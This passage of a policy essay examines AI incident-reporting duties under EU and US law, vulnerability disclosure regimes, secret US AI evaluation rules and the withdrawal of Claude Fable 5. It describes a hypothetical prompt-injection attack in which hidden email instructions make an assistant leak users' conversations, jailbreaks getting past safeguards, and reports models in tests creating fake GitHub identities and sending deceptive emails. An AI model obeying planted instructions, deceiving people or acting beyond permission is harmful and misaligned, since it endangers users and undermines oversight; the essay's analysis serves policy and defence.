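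A chatbot available only on a website is therefore probably not covered. But most leading developers also offer phone or desktop apps, which are covered. The Act treats a product's "remote data processing" as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or is responsible for its design, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot app can do very little without the model on the developer's servers. If attackers exploit a flaw in those servers through the app, the developer should probably assume it has to report.

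The duties of a company that builds an app on someone else's model are harder to predict, because the company neither designed nor controls the model. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must still tell whoever maintains the component about the flaw, unless it can confirm that they already know. If a model counts as a component, companies that build on it would have a legal duty to warn its developer about some flaws.

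### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose a developer listed on a US stock exchange has its European headquarters in Belgium, is subject to NIS2, and offers an AI assistant as a phone app. Attackers send emails containing hidden instructions. When the assistant reads one, it sends the user's past conversations, some of them about health, to the attackers. The victims live in the EU and the United States, and the developer has no fix. At 09:00 on Wednesday 3 February 2027, after a short investigation, its engineers are reasonably certain of what has happened.

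The EU reporting deadlines start when a manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event. Freshfields reports that under the Commission's guidance this happens once an initial assessment gives a "reasonable degree of certainty", and Orrick adds that awareness should be read consistently with the GDPR and NIS2. The developer therefore can't wait for a complete explanation before reporting.

At noon a US security agency that has been watching the attackers asks the developer to tell nobody.

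| Latest time | Duty | Who must be told | Clause that permits delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | CRA and NIS2 early warnings | Belgium's cybersecurity authorities; ENISA (CRA only) | Only for the security interests of an EU member state |
| Saturday 6 February, 09:00 | CRA and NIS2 notifications | The same bodies | The same; the CRA can also limit what ENISA receives |
| Saturday 6 February, 09:00 | GDPR Article 33 | Belgium's data-protection authority | "Where feasible", with reasons for lateness |
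| Without undue delay | GDPR Article 34 | Affected people in the EU | National or EU laws made under Article 23 |
| Thursday 11 February | SEC disclosure, if the company decides on 5 February that the leak is material | Investors | The Attorney General's written finding |
| Friday 5 March | California breach notice | Affected Californians | A law-enforcement finding that notice would impede a criminal investigation |

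**At hour 3**, the agency has only asked the developer to stay silent, which creates no legal duty to do so. The developer's legal duties therefore don't conflict, though refusing may be awkward. The developer should tell the agency which deadlines are coming and ask whether the agency intends to obtain a binding order or the Attorney General's finding.

The two early warnings due by hour 24 merely duplicate each other. NIS2 and the CRA don't require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm an EU member state's essential security interests. A Belgian agency might be able to use that exception, but the exception doesn't protect American interests. The developer can keep the warnings short, and a confidential report to Belgian officials need not alert the attackers. If the reporting platform is down, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells manufacturers to file once it is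 working again. They can contact the national authority directly in the meantime.

At **hour 72**, three more reports are due, even though it is a Saturday, because the EU deadlines include weekends. The reports overlap, but the authorities need different facts. The cybersecurity authorities need to know about the flaw and how attackers use it. The data-protection authority needs to know how many people the leak affects, what it exposed and what could happen to them. Sending it the attackers' exact wording would add a risk without helping it do its job. A developer that has signed the EU's AI code of practice may also have to report to the AI Office by Monday, if the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

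**Telling users.** The agency's request conflicts most directly with users' interests here. Users who hear about the leak can disconnect their email or delete old conversations, but a message to thousands of people will reach the attackers too. Under EU data-protection guidance, an organisation may delay telling people on the advice of law-enforcement authorities if telling them would damage an investigation. Article 23 of the GDPR also lets the EU and its member states restrict the duty by law for reasons that include national security. If a Belgian authority properly invoked such a law, the GDPR itself would suspend the duty, which would remove the conflict.

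A binding American order to tell nobody would create the only true conflict in the example. The GDPR has no clause that lets a foreign order override Article 34, so the developer would have to break one law or the other unless it could get the order narrowed.

The developer can stop the leak by switching off the assistant's access to email, even without a fix for the underlying weakness. Telling users about the leak then gives attackers nothing they can use against this product. The developer can tell users that data leaked, what data was involved and what steps to take, without describing the hidden instructions. The agency may object to the switch-off too, since the attackers would notice it, but few people would accept that a company should let attackers keep copying medical conversations so that an agency can watch.

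**Day 8.** The SEC disclosure is due on Thursday 11 February. A phone call from a security agency doesn't postpone it, but the Attorney General's written finding does, which again removes the conflict. The finding doesn't affect the European duties. If the developer has already written to users in Germany and France, journalists probably know about the leak, so delaying the notice to investors protects very little. California's exception depends on a criminal investigation, so an agency that only gathers intelligence may not be able to invoke it.

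Even during a lawful delay, the developer must not mislead anyone. If it ran an advertisement on 9 February promising that conversations are "private and secure", it would risk an FTC case that it might have avoided by staying silent.

The CRA's final report is due 14 days after the first corrective or mitigating measure, so the deadline may fall before the developer has a real fix. If switching off email access on 3 February counts as such a measure, the report is due on 17 February. If only a patch released on 1 March counts, it is due on 15 March. The final NIS2 report is due on 6 March either way.

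### Italy's case against OpenAI

A company can be open with the public and still get into trouble for not telling the right regulator. On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI published an explanation four days later and said it was contacting the affected subscribers.

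Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data at the end of that month. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million. It had found that OpenAI failed to notify it of the breach, trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told users too little about this and lacked age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period.

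The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment doesn't mean that companies may ignore Article 33, and most of the findings behind the fine concerned matters other than the failure to notify. The case is more useful for showing how many authorities a company may have to notify. A company with a main establishment in the EU can generally deal with one lead authority. A company without one, as OpenAI was in March 2023, must notify the authority in every member state where people are affected. A start-up with users across Europe but no office there could therefore have to file up to 27 versions of the same report within 72 hours.

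### When authorities may keep a report from each other

The national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that receives a manufacturer's CRA report normally passes it on to the CSIRTs of every other member state where the product is available. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the first CSIRT may delay passing the report on.

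If the reason is the content of the report, the CSIRT must first conclude that the security risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and that restrictions on handling wouldn't be enough. The usual restriction is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. At least one of four further conditions must also hold:

- the manufacturer expects to provide a patch, user guidance or another effective measure within 72 hours;
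- the report contains enough information for someone to build an attack, particularly if people with little skill could do it;
- the CSIRT can share enough of the report for the others to protect their countries without the rest;
- the CSIRT is acting as a trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and those involved haven't yet consented to wider sharing.

Under the first condition, the CSIRT must share the report if the promised measure hasn't arrived after 72 hours. Under the second and third, it must share the full report once an effective measure is available. The hidden-email attack would fit the second condition well, because a one-paragraph description might be enough to copy it. The Belgian CSIRT could also use the third, telling its counterparts only that people should disconnect the assistant from email. But user guidance counts as a measure, so effective advice could end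 the delay long before there is a patch.

The regulation also lets a CSIRT withhold a report from a particular counterpart that has been hacked or can't keep the information confidential. The recitals give outdated software and serious resource shortages as examples. If the reporting platform itself is compromised, the CSIRT may stop sharing through it until ENISA confirms it is secure again.

The CSIRT may delay sharing a report but never has to, and if it does, it must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it intends to share the report. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) wrongly says the CSIRT may also delay sharing with ENISA. A separate clause in the CRA limits ENISA's access, but only to the 72-hour report on an exploited vulnerability. For the clause to apply, the manufacturer must indicate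 that one of three conditions is met: attackers have used the flaw only in the first CSIRT's country, sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, general information about the product and the exploit, and that someone has invoked security grounds.

None of this lets the manufacturer delay its own report, and it has no effect on the GDPR.

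### Is a register of unfixed flaws itself a target?

While the EU was negotiating the CRA, dozens of security experts warned in an October 2023 open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of software with unfixed vulnerabilities. Hackers who gained access to the list could use it, and so could governments that wanted to spy. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but added the clauses on delay.

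Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, objected despite those clauses, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Both pointed out that most member states have no law or formal policy on how their governments may keep or use information about vulnerabilities. The Hacking Policy Council warned specifically about its use for intelligence and surveillance. The Coalition added that a manufacturer might unknowingly file a report through a compromised platform, because ENISA has to warn the CSIRTs of a break-in but not the manufacturers. ENISA's advice to wait during an outage doesn't solve this, since a compromised platform may appear to work normally.

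The main reply is that the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so keeping one from national authorities hides a active threat from people who could protect hospitals and companies. The delegated regulation justifies sharing reports on the grounds that they give CSIRTs an overview of the threats in their territory and let them put protective measures in place. ENISA also reports that national CSIRTs, manufacturers and others tested the platform's security before its launch, and that it will be tested again.

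This is a good answer for a flaw that criminals are exploiting widely, but a weaker one for a flaw that a single group is using quietly against a few targets, because a leak could let many other attackers use it. The regulation accepts that some reports could be enough to build an attack without further research. The register may also become more dangerous, because ENISA plans to add voluntary reports of vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited. The argument that attackers already know about the flaw would not apply to those.

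The security risk depends largely on what manufacturers put in their reports. A CSIRT seldom needs a working prompt to warn the public, and a register without prompts would be much less useful to attackers.

### Finding jailbreaks needs stored conversations

Security and privacy law can also conflict when there has been no leak. A developer has to search old conversations to learn whether anyone has used a newly reported jailbreak, but the GDPR bars it from keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that its 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers". Some of those customers handle medical or legal records and may have their own duties to limit storage.

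Storing conversations for longer helps a developer investigate a jailbreak but makes a data breach worse. Suppose criminals begin using a jailbreak on 1 June and a researcher reports it on 15 July. A developer that keeps conversations for 30 days can search back only to 15 June, so it has lost the records of the first two weeks of attacks. If it kept conversations for 90 days, it could find all the attacks, but a thief who broke in would get about three times as many conversations.

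This trade-off is difficult, but the duties don't truly conflict. The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping data, and its introductory text accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process data, as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. A developer therefore has to justify the period it chooses. It could keep conversations flagged by its classifiers longer than the rest, replace account names with codes and let only a few investigators see the text. Deleting everything that wasn't flagged would be a mistake, because a successful new jailbreak is one that the classifiers missed.

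An order to preserve data can come closer to a true conflict. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, and its duty to keep preserving new conversations ended that September. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but the exception probably does not cover millions of conversations from users who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

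### The EU's proposed single reporting point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing the duplication. This proposal is also called the Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. Companies would report an incident once, through a single entry point developed by ENISA, which would forward the report to the right authorities. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the GDPR deadline for telling the authority would rise from 72 to 96 hours, and the duty would focus on higher-risk breaches. In the Belgian example, the data-protection report would be due on Sunday morning instead of Saturday.

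None of this is law yet. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that would replace the single EU entry point with one in each country, plus an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council kept the proposed 96-hour deadline. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, which it must do before negotiations can begin. On 23 November, Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* still described the package as a proposal, so the 72-hour deadline remains in force.

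The Council's version would let a developer with a European headquarters file in one place. A company without one might still have to use several national portals, although the Council also wants more harmonised rules for cross-border incidents. National portals have a security advantage, because a break-in or failure at one would affect fewer reports. CENTR, which represents Europe's national domain registries, had warned that a single EU portal could make reporting less resilient and weaken the relationship between authorities and the operators they work with.

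The Commission's proposal does not cover AI incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the six sets of rules that the proposal would affect: NIS2, the GDPR, the CRA, and the laws on financial firms' IT, critical infrastructure and digital identity. The AI Act is not on the list, and Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* also describes AI incident reporting as not yet included. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks for it to be added. The association also wants one template and a common 72-hour deadline that starts only when a company has confirmed an incident. This would spare companies from reporting false alarms, but it would also give a company a later deadline if it investigated slowly.

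A single portal would reduce paperwork but not the number of regulators. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects it to have a limited effect, partly because some parallel duties would stay outside the portal and partly because regulators in different countries could still bring separate cases over the same facts. An AI developer's duty to report to the AI Office, for example, would stay outside the portal.

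## When do governments keep findings secret, and with what justification?

A government that learns of a dangerous flaw can tell the people who can fix it, or keep it secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. Agencies have made this choice about ordinary software for decades. Since June 2026 the US government has also kept secret much of what it learns from testing AI models, along with the rules under which it tests them. It has good reasons to hide the test questions but much weaker reasons to hide the rules.

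### Fixing a flaw or using it

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and also helps to protect American ones. For years it reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. Somebody stole the NSA's exploit, EternalBlue, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, making it available to criminals and spies. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread to about 150 countries, briefly disrupting Britain's National Health Service. RAND's figures suggest that outsiders rarely rediscover a well-chosen flaw, but they don't measure the risk of theft.

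That November the White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which US agencies use to decide what to do with such flaws. "Equities" are the agencies' interests in a flaw. Versions of the process had existed since 2008, according to Threatpost. An agency that learns of a new, non-public vulnerability notifies the NSA, which runs the secretariat. Other agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, can then claim an interest, and a review board settles disagreements. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the vendor within seven business days when possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider a year later, according to The Washington Times (2017).

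The board weighs four kinds of interest:

- defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would get and install a fix;
- operations: how useful the flaw is to spies, police or the military, and whether they have another way to get the same result;
- commerce: what would happen to American companies if people learned that the government had known;
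- foreign relations: how disclosure or secrecy would affect other countries.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, but outsiders can do little to check whether the review board follows it. The first public figures, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, show that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. It had first considered ten of them in earlier years, so the reviews sometimes lead to disclosure. The government did not know how many of the 39 the vendors had patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the government also did not reveal how many flaws it had kept secret. Without that number, readers cannot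 work out what share it disclosed, or whether it tends to favor fixing flaws over keeping them.

One critic told Dark Reading that the review process's exception for flaws obtained under non-disclosure agreements is a problem because such agreements are reportedly very common in the vulnerability market. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company for a way into a locked iPhone, then declined to submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid a review by buying the use of a method without its technical details.

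Another complaint is that the process is policy, not law. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst, said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since addressed part of this by requiring intelligence agencies to tell its intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit, according to the statute reproduced on congress.wiki. The committees also get a yearly classified report, but Congress has not told the agencies which flaws to disclose.

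The process covers vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which may or may not include jailbreaks, but the same conflict of interest applies to them. An agency that could jailbreak an AI assistant used by a foreign ministry might want the jailbreak to keep working, even though criminals could use it against other people.

### China's 48-hour rule

The American process mainly concerns flaws that the government finds or buys. In China, rules in force since September 2021 require companies that supply software or network equipment there to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the Chinese rules also require reports of vulnerabilities that attackers are not yet exploiting, so the ministry learns of flaws that nobody has used or fixed.

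The rules also bar finders from publishing a vulnerability before the supplier has a fix, unless they have assessed the need with the supplier and reported to the authorities. Finders may not release tools made for exploiting the vulnerability, or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's supplier.

Some of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, which also discourages publishing before a patch. The difference became clear with Log4Shell. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer followed coordinated disclosure by reporting the vulnerability to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the affected software. The next month the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government.

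Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some tied to China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese spies may therefore learn of a flaw before users can patch it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The timing is consistent with that, but the hackers could also have improved for other reasons.

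It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules. If it does, a researcher in Shanghai could report a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 to OpenAI but not to CERT/CC or Britain's AISI, which are best placed to find out whether other companies' models have the same flaw.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

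The order also called for a voluntary framework to be ready within 60 days. Under it, developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model before everyone else. The government's access can last up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners. Most press accounts instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release, which could be considerably later. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

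Giving this job to the NSA makes some sense because few other organisations know as much about advanced attacks. But the NSA could also use a model that finds unknown security holes. For up to 30 days, the government might be able to search other people's software with a model that the software's defenders don't yet have. The VEP would presumably apply to any flaws the agencies found, but the order doesn't mention it.

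The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a biological weapon would not reach a threshold based on it.

Finally, the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, run it with companies and open-source projects. It collects vulnerability reports, coordinates scanning so that organisations don't search the same code, and helps get patches to the most important systems first. This could ease some of the pressure on the maintainers who were struggling with AI-generated reports in the spring.

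Companies will use Gold Eagle only if they trust it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that companies will hesitate to share vulnerabilities and details of how their models behave if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or antitrust claims. They may also wonder what the military and intelligence agencies will do with an unfixed flaw. The White House describes Gold Eagle as a way to patch flaws, but the order does not forbid agencies from using a reported flaw in their own operations first. A published rule against this would give companies a reason to report without revealing anything about any particular vulnerability.

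### The framework that only participants could read

The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete. Observers had expected to read it because the order classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them it would stay private.

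Some of the framework leaked within days. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Several officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review.

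The most practical complaint comes from smaller companies, which can't tell whether their next model is covered, or what they would have to do, without seeing the rules. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), developers of open-weight models said they were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on both the left and the right wanted the framework published.

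A developer might reasonably doubt that it was safe to decline the voluntary framework, because the government had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. That doubt weakens the argument that a voluntary framework needs less publicity than a law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

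Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose much of their value within weeks because new models were already going through review. In September it narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government on producing documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any.

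According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld every page and said it could not separate any part for release. It gave three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential communications and internal legal and policy advice.

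The national-security ground protects only information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, which US rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested a document. The claim that none of the seven pages could safely be released is harder to accept. One provision reportedly confirms that the framework does not restrict open models after release, and publishing that sentence could hardly cause the "grave damage to national security" that the government warned of in its letter. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed in early November.

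### CAISI stops publishing and AISI carries on

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used to publish some of its evaluations, including its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading American models. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

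The pause continued after the framework was complete. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the centre still was not publishing its research and had no permanent director. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared political influence over the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

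Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through other organisations. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of models' chemistry knowledge that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other researchers can use such a test, but they cannot learn from it what the government found when it examined a particular model.

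AISI, the centre's British counterpart, has continued to publish results for named models. In April it announced that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a network in three of ten attempts, as *Policy Pulse* reported. In August it disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI also disclosed that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. This disclosure was embarrassing, but readers needed it to understand the result.

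AISI withholds a lot. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and would publish only some of its results. One early report compared five models identified only by colour. Because companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily, it may also be cautious about publishing results that would upset them.

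Funding could explain part of the difference between the two countries. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, so it would probably publish less than AISI even if it were free to publish. But this doesn't explain why it stopped altogether, especially since it had already written reports of this kind.

### Which information needs protecting

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the framework private. The usual arguments for secrecy are that a test loses its value once developers know what is in it, and that the results may show attackers which model to use and what to try. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good, or even know who helped shape the framework. The arguments for secrecy and Ibrahim's objection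 are each right about some of the information.

The case for secrecy is strongest for **test contents**. Later models could learn published questions in training, and a developer that wanted to avoid being covered could train its model to fail them. Some questions and answers would also help attackers directly. Secrecy may let a bad question go unnoticed, but the government can give a few outside experts security clearances to check the questions. It can also publish harmless questions once it stops using them.

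The case for secrecy is weaker for **thresholds**. A developer that knew the exact passing score might stop training just short of it, or adjust the model to score slightly lower. But the leading companies are best able to do this, and they are also the most likely to learn the threshold under the order. The government would lose little by keeping the exact score secret along with the test, because the score is not much use without it. It could still publish a description in words, such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help", which would tell smaller companies roughly where they stand. OpenAI already publishes a similar description for the "Critical" level in its risk rules.

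Whether governments should keep **results** secret depends largely on how detailed they are. A list of the systems that a model broke into would help attackers until the owners fixed them. An overall success rate would help attackers much less, and they can usually test a released model themselves. The rate may be more useful to them if the model is open-weight and they can run it without safeguards. But hospitals and banks also need to know that such a model exists, and they are less likely than criminal groups to have tested it themselves.

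Published results also let outsiders find mistakes. Because AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, anyone can calculate that its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. If the NSA director designated a model based on ten attempts, an outsider who knew this could question the decision. Under the present arrangement, the developer might be the only one told the number of attempts, and it may not complain if it wants to keep the government's goodwill.

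The case for secrecy is weakest for review procedures. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how to request a review, who conducts it, how long it takes, or whether a company can appeal. These are the facts a company most needs before it decides whether to take part. A few details deserve protection, such as where the government stores a model or how it guards the building. The government also has reason to withhold some trusted partners' names, because a thief who wanted an unreleased model might attack the partner with the weakest security. It could still publish how it chooses partners.

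Secret procedures also make it harder to correct unfair treatment. A start-up that loses a place on the partner list to a larger rival can't show that officials broke their own rules if it doesn't know the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI, argued that oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would not necessarily be more open, as CAISI's silence shows, but it would have less reason than the NSA to keep its working methods secret.

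### A classified finding and a public safety document

Government secrecy can also affect what a developer may write about its own model. Suppose the NSA tells three of a developer's employees, who have security clearances, that the company's new model can break into a type of equipment used in power stations, and that this finding is classified. The developer plans to release the model the following week, and its draft system card reads, "Our tests found no ability to attack industrial equipment." That sentence accurately describes the developer's own tests, but the company now knows that readers would wrongly conclude from it that the model lacks this ability.

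Disclosing the finding without permission could be a crime. Publishing the sentence unchanged could break the state laws against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, if the risk is serious enough for those laws to cover. The developer can avoid both violations by deleting the sentence. The state laws allow redaction for national security, so the developer could publish the rest and say that it removed something for that reason. If that explanation would reveal the finding, it could give a vaguer one. It should not replace the deleted sentence with another reassurance.

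This only works if somebody compares the draft with the finding. The employees who write the system card may have no clearance, and their cleared colleagues can't tell them what is wrong with it. One of the three should read every safety document before publication and have the authority to remove a claim without explaining why. The developer should also leave the finding out of the draft, because state law requires it to keep an unredacted copy. That copy would otherwise put classified information in an ordinary company archive, where an Illinois auditor without a clearance might read it.

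A better solution is to ask the NSA for a summary the developer can publish. Intelligence agencies often write a short version of a secret report for people without clearances, leaving out how they obtained the information. Here it might read, "Government testing found a higher risk to industrial equipment than the developer's own tests did." The best time to ask is before handing over the model, when the developer still has some bargaining power. The developer can also improve its own tests and publish the results, but it should first ask the agency whether a test prompted by the classified finding would itself be classified.

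Keeping a finding secret limits what the developer can tell others, but it doesn't make the model any safer to release. The developer should therefore delay the release or add safeguards if it would have done so after getting the same result from its own test.

European law is harder to satisfy. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must explain to the AI Office, in its Model Report, why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It can't honestly rely on a test it knows is misleading, and the AI Office's duty of confidentiality doesn't permit an American company to send it US secrets. Since 2007, the United States and the EU have had an agreement on protecting the classified information they exchange, so the US government could share the finding with the EU. The developer should ask the government to do this, and should hold back the European release until it can write an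 honest report.

If the model is already on sale in Europe, the developer can no longer wait. The AI Office can demand information from the developer under the AI Act, which has no obvious exception for another country's secrets. If it demanded the NSA's finding and the US government refused to release it, the developer would have conflicting duties. The developer could restrict the model and tell the AI Office that US law prevented a full answer, but only the US and the EU could remove the conflict.

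## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show?

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. It was responding to a jailbreak that Anthropic and many outside experts considered trivial. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so much of what is known comes from Anthropic or from journalists' anonymous sources.

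### From release to withdrawal

Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low when the models came out on 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had upset officials by giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the models were released.

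Officials knew that Fable 5 was coming. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped to test its safeguards in the preceding weeks.

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Why they were testing it is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, but they give no date, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic knew about the finding before officials did.

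On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. Officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

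At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said that until then the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but the letter contained no details.

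The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. The accounts below come mainly from Axios, including its later article *They screwed us* (2026), and from Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government approved the release? | Yes, explicitly, says Anthropic | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, says an unnamed official |
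| How much warning did Anthropic get on Friday? | A call at 1 pm gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat, says an unnamed source | Officials had already spent hours asking it to withdraw the model, says an unnamed official |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No, says an unnamed source | Yes, its chief executive would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model, says the presidential adviser David Sacks |
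| Did officials suspect Chinese access? | They never raised it in talks about the jailbreak, says a spokesperson | Yes, says an unnamed source who spoke to Semafor |

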